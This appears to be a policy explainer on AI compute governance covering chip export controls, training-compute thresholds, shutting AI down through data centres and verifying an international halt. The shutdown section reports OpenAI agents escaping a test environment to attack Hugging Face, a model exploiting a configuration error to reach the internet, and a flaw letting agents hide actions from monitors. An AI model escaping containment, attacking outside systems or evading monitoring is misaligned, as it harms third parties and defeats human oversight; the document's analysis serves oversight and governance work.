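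Such a refusal is effective because the buyer has few other suppliers. TSMC itself depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China's experience shows how hard these firms are to replace. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Some supply still gets past the restrictions. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

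Sastry and colleagues also discuss more drastic measures, such as limiting the speed of links between chips so that nobody can assemble a huge cluster, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

### Thresholds and customer checks

Several laws already regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ calculations and requires the larger developers to publish safety plans. A US federal reporting requirement with the same threshold ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. None of these rules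 bans training above the threshold.

Customer checks require the company that supplies the computing to find out who is using it. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making US cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but ChinaTalk reports that the government never implemented it.

The US Commerce Department instead introduced a form of customer check through export law, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing. The limit also applies to chips already installed abroad, so an operator in Malaysia may need American permission to take on a new customer.

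Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that its chip supplier knew about the prohibited use. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to demand this information.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives 750.

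At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ calculations. But at 10% of peak speed and 10¹⁴ calculations per reply, they could run a large chatbot, producing nearly 130 million replies a day. The rule therefore restricts training much more than inference.

The rule also leaves gaps. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a customer could rent a little less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. An export or a transfer abroad triggers the rule, so chips in the United States seem to fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, could cover rentals themselves if the Commerce Department found a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

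### Export controls keep changing

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed how strict the restrictions are. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced what Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calls "a global rationing system". Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, countries under arms embargoes would have had none, and dozens of other countries would have had national quotas. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that companies with a worldwide authorisation would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

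The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement is narrower, but it still requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks resellers there may send chips on to China.

In December 2025 the administration also decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip as fast as the H100 but with more memory. McGuire argued that, until at least 2028, China could not produce as much computing power in a year on its own as three million H200s would provide. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If these were all H200s, they would match Huawei's expected output for 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has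 since stopped H200 shipments to China.

Congress may soon make the controls harder to loosen. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. None of these bills is law yet.

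### Can a chip report where it is?

Export controls depend on knowing where chips go after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

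One proposed method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, so a reply within that time means the chip is at most 500 km away. Smugglers can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the method can show that a chip is close to where its owner claims.

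In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its processors for government audits. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Location checks can reveal missing chips, but not who is renting the chips that are still in place.

Informants could help find the others. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers. It still needs to pass the House.

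### Conditions on permits and land

Governments can also set conditions when a company needs a permit, a grid connection or public land, but in practice these mostly concern power, water and noise. Even the Texas audit included no questions for developers about what their models can do.

In January 2025 Biden went further, ordering federal agencies to lease land for AI data centres to developers that would meet security standards and help assess the national security risks of models built there. Trump revoked the order that July but kept the offer of federal land. Developers can easily avoid such conditions as long as private land is available, and a state that demands much more than its neighbours may lose the project.

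### Do the limits still work as AI improves?

Thresholds get out of date because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. McGuire also reports that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. A fixed threshold therefore applies to more and more new models, yet developers can reproduce today's frontier abilities while staying below it.

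OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights, shows how a capable model can stay below a training-compute threshold. Stanford HAI found that it matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to better selection of its training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token, so OLMo would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Once trained, a model of this size fits on a single H100.

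Supporters of compute governance reply that new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models. Grok 4 is no longer at the frontier, so a small model that matches it is not evidence that small developers can match the leaders. A threshold can give governments some warning about an ability before cheaper models have it. Sastry and colleagues also want regulators to revise their limits periodically, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold.

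This reply works best for dangers that governments can prepare for in a year or two, for example by fixing vulnerable software, and less well for abilities that remain dangerous however old the model is. Lowering the threshold to cover every model with such an ability would eventually bring universities and small companies under rules meant for a handful of firms.

Inference poses a different problem because companies can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training. Two models trained with the same amount of computing may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators can partly solve this by limiting access to all computing, as the November export rule mostly does. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Large-scale inference also needs many chips, which are still visible.

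Small-scale inference is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues concede that anyone with a copy of a model may be able to run it on modest hardware, where regulators are unlikely to find it. They conclude that governments must regulate the development of frontier models, because acting after the weights have spread may be too late. They also advise leaving small-scale computing unregulated to protect privacy. They accept that specialised models with dangerous abilities may need little computing. Governments need other tools for those models, such as controls on the materials for biological weapons.

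### Does concentration give too much power to a few?

The same concentration that makes AI easier to regulate gives a few companies and two governments unusual power. A cloud company can favour its own models over a tenant's, or refuse to renew a competitor's lease. The United States can decide which customers a data centre in Thailand may serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule immediately disrupts Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval, because companies based in Israel cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. China has less influence abroad because it has few chips to spare, but it has great power over its own companies.

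Governments may hesitate to regulate companies they depend on. In 2025 Congress dropped a bill that would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Under the H200 deal, the US government was to receive 25% of the payments, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), so it would have earned money from sales it was supposed to police. When Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring him back, and it did so 11 days after he left.

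Nvidia's influence has limits, though. A House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, even though the White House's AI adviser opposed it. The Commerce Department issued its remote access rule in the same month that Trump was helping Huang. These examples suggest that companies can delay controls for a year or more, but have trouble stopping them once both parties want them. They are weaker evidence about domestic AI safety rules, which aren't meant to hold back a foreign rival.

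### Public and sovereign computing

Governments can respond to concentrated ownership by building or renting AI data centres themselves. Supporters argue that universities could then study large models without a company's permission, and that regulators could run their own tests. A country with its own capacity would also be less exposed if a foreign supplier cut it off.

So far the public projects are small. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. That is less than 0.4% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund to support several larger "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. At 2.2 kW per chip and $38 billion per gigawatt, each would cost around $8 billion.

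Critics doubt that such sites would make a country independent. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on an American designer, a Taiwanese factory and US export policy. Stargate UAE has a local owner, G42, but its listed user is OpenAI. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a government that does not keep paying for upgrades will fall behind.

State ownership can also concentrate power in the government, especially where courts and parliaments are weak. A government that owns the main source of computing could deny it to critics or use it for surveillance.

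The case for public computing is strongest for research and independent testing, which need far less capacity than frontier development. A regulator with a few thousand chips could run many existing models and check a company's claims. Matching the largest companies would require tens of billions of dollars, and most of that money would go to the same chip makers that supply those companies.

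## Could AI systems be shut down through their data centres?

The answer depends on whether a company or government wants to end a training run, withdraw a model from its users, stop every copy of a model, or halt AI computing in general. A large training run occupies one campus or a few linked ones, so whoever controls those sites can end it. A finished model can run on as few as two servers, so stopping every copy could mean reaching nearly every computer able to run it.

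### From the job to the grid

People can intervene at five levels. The lowest is the job, a single program such as a training run or a chatbot service. The next four are the cluster of computers that runs the job, the network that links the cluster to the outside world, the building's power supply and the public grid.

| Level | Who can act | How fast | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | The AI developer | Minutes, once someone notices a problem | The developer's other jobs |
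| Cluster | The chip owner, such as Oracle or Amazon | Minutes to hours | Other clusters |
| Network | The site's operator or its telecoms suppliers | Minutes | The computers, cut off from users |
| Building power | The site's operator | Minutes to hours | Other sites |
| Grid | The utility or grid operator | Seconds to an hour | Sites with backup generators or their own power plants |

The times are rough and assume that staff cooperate. Cutting the network immediately stops users from reaching a model, but a training run inside one campus could continue. Cancelling a training run rarely destroys its progress, because developers regularly save the model's weights. Anyone with the saved files and enough chips can resume the run, so stopping it for good also requires control of those files.

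The chip owner and the developer may disagree about a shutdown. SpaceXAI rents capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and Cleanview reports that either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI's staff could probably cut Anthropic off within minutes, but they might need a government order to do it lawfully unless the contract has an emergency clause.

### OpenAI stops its own systems

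In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems entirely on their own.

OpenAI could have cancelled its agents' jobs at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but it did not know that it needed to. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

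OpenAI then paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It checked each type of work separately before restarting it. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. These steps applied to research and training, so customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released.

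OpenAI has since set a time limit for decisions. Automatic detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process, from the first sign of trouble to a stop, should therefore take about an hour. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers.

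OpenAI had to pause work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training and internal use of its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tested the research environments by trying to escape from them, and found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed on 1 October.

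Stopping individual jobs depends on monitoring that a capable model may be able to evade. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. Switching off the power supply avoids this weakness, but someone still has to know when to do it.

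OpenAI chose to make both pauses. They show that a developer can stop its most advanced work for days or weeks if it wants to, but not that anyone could force it to stop.

### What else fails with a shared site

Shutting down a whole cloud site would also affect customers who have nothing to do with AI. An accidental outage in Amazon Web Services' northern Virginia region, a large group of data centres, illustrates this. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the outage from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day.

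The cause was a software failure, not a loss of power. It began in the system that looks up network addresses for one of Amazon's databases, then spread to rented servers and the service that distributes traffic among them. Thousands of websites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Snapchat and Amazon's shop, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

The database errors ended after about three hours, but the outage continued for nearly 12 more. Restarting a complicated site can therefore take much longer than stopping it. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was also badly disrupted for hours. Officials who order a shutdown need a way to talk to each other that does not run in the data centres they are switching off.

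A shutdown should have smaller side effects at a campus such as Stargate Abilene, which serves one AI developer, than at a mixed cloud site. The owner of a mixed site can limit the damage by switching off only the AI clusters.

### Why cutting the grid may not stop the computers

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre demand disappeared from the grid in northern Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed part on a transmission line, which made the local voltage dip six times in 82 seconds. The data centres' own equipment, rather than the utility, disconnected them from the grid and switched them to backup power. Most did not return for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 points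 of demand at 25 to 30 substations, the largest being 85 MW.

When customers suddenly stop drawing power, power plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In this case the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and operators had to bring it down. NERC found no serious danger, but warned that larger losses of demand could cause problems.

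A larger incident followed on 22 July 2026, when total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW after another line fault in northern Virginia. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, and the resulting rise in voltage caused a second group to disconnect. PJM reduced the output of power plants and restored the balance in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes the standards allow.

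The grid therefore survived an unplanned loss of about twice what Colossus 2 would draw at full load. Switching off every known AI site would remove much more demand. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 20.4 GW of facility power and would typically be using 12 to 16 GW. That demand is spread over many grids, and operators who had warning could remove it in steps. Even if all 16 GW were on one grid, removing 1 GW every ten minutes would take less than three hours. Operators would also have to bring the sites back in steps.

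But in both Virginia events, the data centres had backup power to keep their computers running. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer giving his own views in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), notes that a data centre can switch to backup power without interrupting its work. If a site has full backup, cutting its grid supply will stop it only when the diesel runs out, commonly after a day or more. Some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup, so they would have to stop most of their work sooner.

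A site that relies on its own power plant, as Colossus 2 did in May 2026, could keep running without grid power for as long as it had gas.

### Texas can disconnect new sites

Texas requires large electricity users to accept possible disconnection as a condition of connecting to the grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, gives the grid operator ERCOT and local utilities several powers over these users.

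The broadest rule applies when ERCOT is so short of power that it has to order blackouts. Utilities can then cut off users who connected at high voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial customers and gas facilities. Utility Dive reports that these users must install shutoff equipment before they can connect. One aim is to avoid a repeat of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power during a winter storm while nearby industrial sites kept running. The rule does not cover older connections, which presumably include the first two buildings at Abilene.

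ERCOT has a weaker power over new sites of 75 MW or more that have enough backup generators to meet at least half their demand. In an emergency, it can require these sites to either start their generators or reduce their demand. Either option helps the grid, but a site that starts its generators doesn't have to stop any computers.

The strictest conditions apply to data centres that share a connection with an existing power plant. The first dispute over the limits of ERCOT's authority concerned a 260 MW AI data centre planned in partnership with Google beside a wind farm in Armstrong County. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the state's utility commission ruled on 24 July 2026 that the site must be able to disconnect completely within 30 minutes of an order, without compensation. The site and its neighbour, which is under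 a similar order, must together give up 525.5 MW. ERCOT should give an hour's warning "when practicable".

The developer, Crusoe, objected that shutting down in 30 minutes could break hardware and lose data. The commission replied that companies accept this risk in return for a faster connection. Gas turbines with a capacity of 933 MW are also under construction at the same location. They have no connection to the grid, so ERCOT's order would not affect any computers they supply. White & Case expects that the 30-minute rule could encourage more companies to go off-grid, which would put them outside ERCOT's power to order a shutdown.

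Senate Bill 6 is also about electricity shortages. If the grid had power to spare, ERCOT could not use the law to disconnect a data centre because an AI system there was behaving dangerously. But the switches, contacts and procedures would already exist if lawmakers added dangerous AI behaviour as a reason for disconnection.

### Who can order a shutdown?

Legislators wrote few existing emergency powers with AI in mind, and most would cover only part of the problem.

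The European Union has the most direct power over models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers only a model's availability to European users, so it would not stop a training run in Texas. Withdrawal can also be incomplete if the developer does not cooperate, as happened in Italy, where DeepSeek's website stayed accessible after the Italian regulator's order.

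In the United States, the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether those facilities include AI data centres. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down fully, but the governor vetoed it. Since the Hugging Face incident, Congressman Ted Lieu's office has publicised a proposed federal "AI Kill Switch Act".

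Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is broader. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, ministers can make regulations to take over property or ban particular activities for up to 30 days. China's Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network communications in an area during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council. The Chinese government also has great informal power over the companies that own the chips.

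A court can sometimes shut down a site for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the NAACP requested an emergency order against the turbines in Mississippi over air pollution, and an order covering every turbine would have switched off Colossus 2. However, courts act slowly compared with a cyberattack.

The US government has the widest reach in practice, because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. It could ask them to shut down their AI systems and expect an answer within hours, though it might lack clear legal power to force them. It would need other governments' help to shut down chips that other companies own abroad.

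### Few sites, many copies

The case for shutting down AI through its data centres is strongest for large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 1.5 million H100-days at 40% of peak speed, so a developer needs about 15,000 H100e to finish in 100 days.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, which take up a terabyte, fits on 13 chips. Two standard eight-chip servers are enough, with some memory left over for running the model.

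| Task | Computing needed | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days | 146,000 H100e | about 120 MW |
| Training run of 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days | 15,000 H100e | about 12 MW |
| One copy of a trillion-weight model | 16 H100e | about 20 kW |

The power figures for training assume hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2. A training run of 10²⁷ calculations needs either one site large enough to find through satellite images and permits, or several smaller sites joined by fast links. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity and include the largest known campuses. A government that could stop work at about 100 sites, most of them in the United States, could therefore stop most training on this scale.

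Runs of 10²⁶ calculations are already harder to stop, because a 12 MW site is small enough to hide among ordinary data centres. Grid regulators may soon know about more of the smaller sites. NERC's draft rules would register sites that connect to the grid at high voltage and have at least 20 MW of demand, including at least 1 MW for computing. NERC wants the register for reliability, but it would also list many more sites to call in an emergency.

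Switching off all 99 known sites might not stop every copy of a model, because roughly 18 GW of IT power would still be running elsewhere. At 20 kW per copy, that is enough for about 900,000 copies of a trillion-weight model. Epoch AI's coverage could be as high as 79%, but even then the remaining computers could run about 200,000 copies.

Small failures also matter much more. Suppose each order to close a site works 99% of the time. A training run at one site will stop with a probability of 99%. If 100 sites each hold a copy of a model, the chance of stopping them all is only

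0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A government that wants to halt AI computing in general can tolerate such failures, because on average 99% of the capacity at those sites would still shut down.

These numbers describe where a model could run, but its weights may be in far fewer places. A developer that keeps its weights secret may have them at a few dozen sites, all known to it, and could then stop every copy by itself. Once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody has a complete list of where the copies are. Shutting down every copy therefore depends on securing the weights before they spread.

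One surviving copy is also less dangerous than a hundred thousand. Two servers running at 10% of peak speed could produce about 2.7 million chatbot replies a day, and Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 92,000 such pairs. Closing the large sites would therefore greatly reduce how much work a model could do. That might be enough to contain a system that needs many agents working at once, but it would help much less if a single copy could do serious harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

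### At sea and in orbit

An undersea data centre is hard to enter but easy to isolate by disconnecting its cables on shore. However, batteries and generators might keep a site such as HiCloud's off Shanghai running for a while. A floating platform that generates its own electricity from waves has no such cables, but its operator could switch it off remotely, and the satellite company that carries its data could disconnect it.

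Satellites have no grid connection either, and nobody can visit them, so the operator's commands are the only practical way to stop the computers. If those commands fail, or the operator refuses to send them, a satellite could keep computing on solar power until its hardware wears out, typically after about five years. Closing its ground stations would cut it off from its users, but laser links might let it reach a station in another country.

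SpaceX could send the same shutdown command to every satellite in its planned orbital network, so a government might need to persuade only one company. But stopping every copy of an AI model would be difficult. Each satellite would have 175 kW for computing, enough for about eight copies of a trillion-weight model, so a million satellites could hold about eight million copies. If even a few satellites did not respond, the attempt to stop every copy would fail.

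### The cost of a cut

Idle equipment is the easiest cost to estimate. It comes to about $7.8 billion a year for each gigawatt of IT power, so OpenAI's 11-day pause would have cost about $235 million if a full gigawatt had stood idle. The real cost was probably lower, because some of the chips could do other work. Stopping all of the world's estimated 34 GW of AI computing would waste about $730 million a day.

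Lost service would cost more. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $126 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers presumably gain more from its models than they pay for them. Hospitals, banks or software companies that depend on AI could suffer losses that nobody has measured, and these would become harder to bear as the halt went on.

Even an expensive halt can be worthwhile if the danger is great enough. For example, a one-day halt costing $10 billion in total would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of preventing $1 trillion in damage. Officials will rarely know that chance with any precision, and they may have only an hour to decide. OpenAI's rule deals with this by making a pause the default when staff cannot rule out a real problem.

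### Why practise?

A shutdown plan that nobody has tried may fail at a step that has little to do with AI. In July, OpenAI's staff did not learn from the company's monitoring what its agents were doing. A drill could show whether the right people receive an alert, whether they have the authority to act, and whether the backup generators start when the site is supposed to lose power. It could also settle whether a 30-minute shutdown damages servers, as Crusoe claims.

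The main objection to an easy way of shutting down AI is that it could be abused. A hostile state could try to trigger a shutdown, and a government could use one against a company it dislikes. Requiring approval from two separate organisations would reduce this risk but slow the response. A switch that works only from inside the building is safer from hackers than one that works over the internet, although it needs trusted staff on site at all hours.

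Shutdown drills are cheap by comparison. Keeping a 1 GW site off for four hours would waste about $3.6 million of equipment time. If the restart took another 12 hours, slightly longer than it took at Amazon, the total would be about $14 million, or less than 0.2% of the site's annual cost.

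## Could states verify or enforce a halt?

States could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Most tools for verifying it without inspectors are still at the research stage, and small hidden clusters would be hard to find with any method. No such limit exists yet. The United States and China, whose support it would need, have agreed only to discuss AI risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

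### What would inspectors have to check?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that declared computing follows the rules and that there is no undeclared computing, which could be in a secret data centre or a secret job at a known one. In practice, they have to find out where the chips are, how many there are and what they are running.

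| Question | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales and export records | In use, with gaps |
| | Satellite images, permits and power data | In use, but poor at finding unknown sites |
| | Chips that report their location | Early use |
| How many are there? | Inspectors who count them, plus cameras | Possible now, with access |
| What are they doing? | Inspectors with continuous access | Possible now, with access |
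| | Devices attached to power and network cables | Research |
| | Security features inside the chips | Partly built, unproven against a state |
| Is anyone hiding a project? | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | In use for other weapons and technologies |

Physical inspections could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also count new chips at the factory, which is practical because TSMC makes almost all leading chips.

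Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. The world had about 20.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026. An inventory that missed 1% of them would leave out about 200,000 H100e, more than the 146,000 needed for a training run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days. ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips smuggled into China is more than 2% of the world total.

Anyone holding the missing chips would still need somewhere to run them. A single site for that run would need about 120 MW, and its owner would have to hide the construction, power supply and cooling. The Federation of American Scientists adds that images taken during construction can show a building's foundations, which analysts might use to estimate how many rows of racks it will hold.

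### What are the chips doing?

An inspector who has counted the chips still has to tell training from inference. A meter on the power cable might detect the regular swings in electricity use during a large training run, but an operator could try to disguise them by giving the chips extra work whenever they pause. Network traffic also offers a clue, because chips exchange far more data in training than in inference.

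A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps a record of what the chips computed, and inspectors choose pieces at random and run them again on a computer they trust. If a fraction f of the pieces breaks the rules and the inspectors check n of them, then

chance of finding a violation = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator who cheats on 1% of the work. This works only if the record of the work is complete, so it has to come from a source the operator cannot tamper with.

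*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks that could back each other up. One uses the chips' own security features, two use external devices that engineers could fit to existing chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The equipment also has to protect companies' secrets, such as model weights, from a rival country's inspectors, so the ideal device would report only whether the site is following the rules.

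### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt, potentially for decades, the development of superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods.

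| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² calculations | Unrestricted |
| More than 16 H100e in one place | Only at monitored sites |
| Running existing models | Allowed |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |

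The training limit is very low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and a recent frontier run takes about 25 times as many. The chip limit is less strict for inference, because anyone who already had a trillion-weight model could still run one copy on 16 H100s without monitoring.

The research ban is meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the training limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ calculations in four years' time would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. They would verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new idea doesn't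 require a building or power supply that a satellite could photograph.

Critics also object that the plan leaves the chips in place, so a country that quit the treaty could start a banned run immediately. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about a day, which would give other countries almost no time to react. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They also concede that governments could misuse the monitoring powers, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

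*Keep the Future Human* (2023) outlines a treaty that relies more on hardware. Chips would report their computing use to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improve, and countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips. MIRI's plan could start sooner, because it uses inspectors until secure chips are available.

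### Could a cheat train on many small sites?

Scher and colleagues' limit would allow a cluster of 16 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, that cluster would take nine days to reach 10²² calculations and two and a half years to reach 10²⁴. Ten such clusters working together would reach 10²⁴ in three months. Reaching 10²⁶ in 100 days would take about 900 clusters.

The clusters would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, this way, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. Each group of chips trained separately for 100 steps before it exchanged compressed updates with the others. The company reported that the chips were busy for 83% of the time, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. At 83%, the run of 10²⁶ would need about 1,100 clusters instead of 900. Infrequent exchanges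 can also make each calculation less useful, in which case the run would need even more clusters.

The largest documented run of this kind by March 2026 was probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, it took

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ calculations.

That is about half of the draft treaty's limit and a two-hundredth of a frontier run. This figure is weak evidence of what a determined state could do, because developers with access to large data centres have little reason to spread their work out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a ban would lead cheats to try highly distributed training.

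Spreading a project out makes each site harder to find but gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors have a 1% chance of discovering any given site, ten sites have a 90% chance of all staying hidden. For 900 sites, the chance is about one in 8,000. A state hiding a project would therefore do better with a few medium-sized sites. Ten sites of 12 MW could together complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days, and each is small enough to pass for an ordinary data centre. Stopping such a run depends mainly on chip records, since each site would need the equivalent of about 15,000 H100 chips.

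### Are sites at sea or in orbit harder to verify?

An undersea data centre has no cooling fans for a satellite to count, but its sealed modules would help inspectors. They could count the chips on land before the operator sealed a module, and nobody could then add or remove any without a crane ship. On the high seas, inspectors would need the consent of the ship's flag state to board it.

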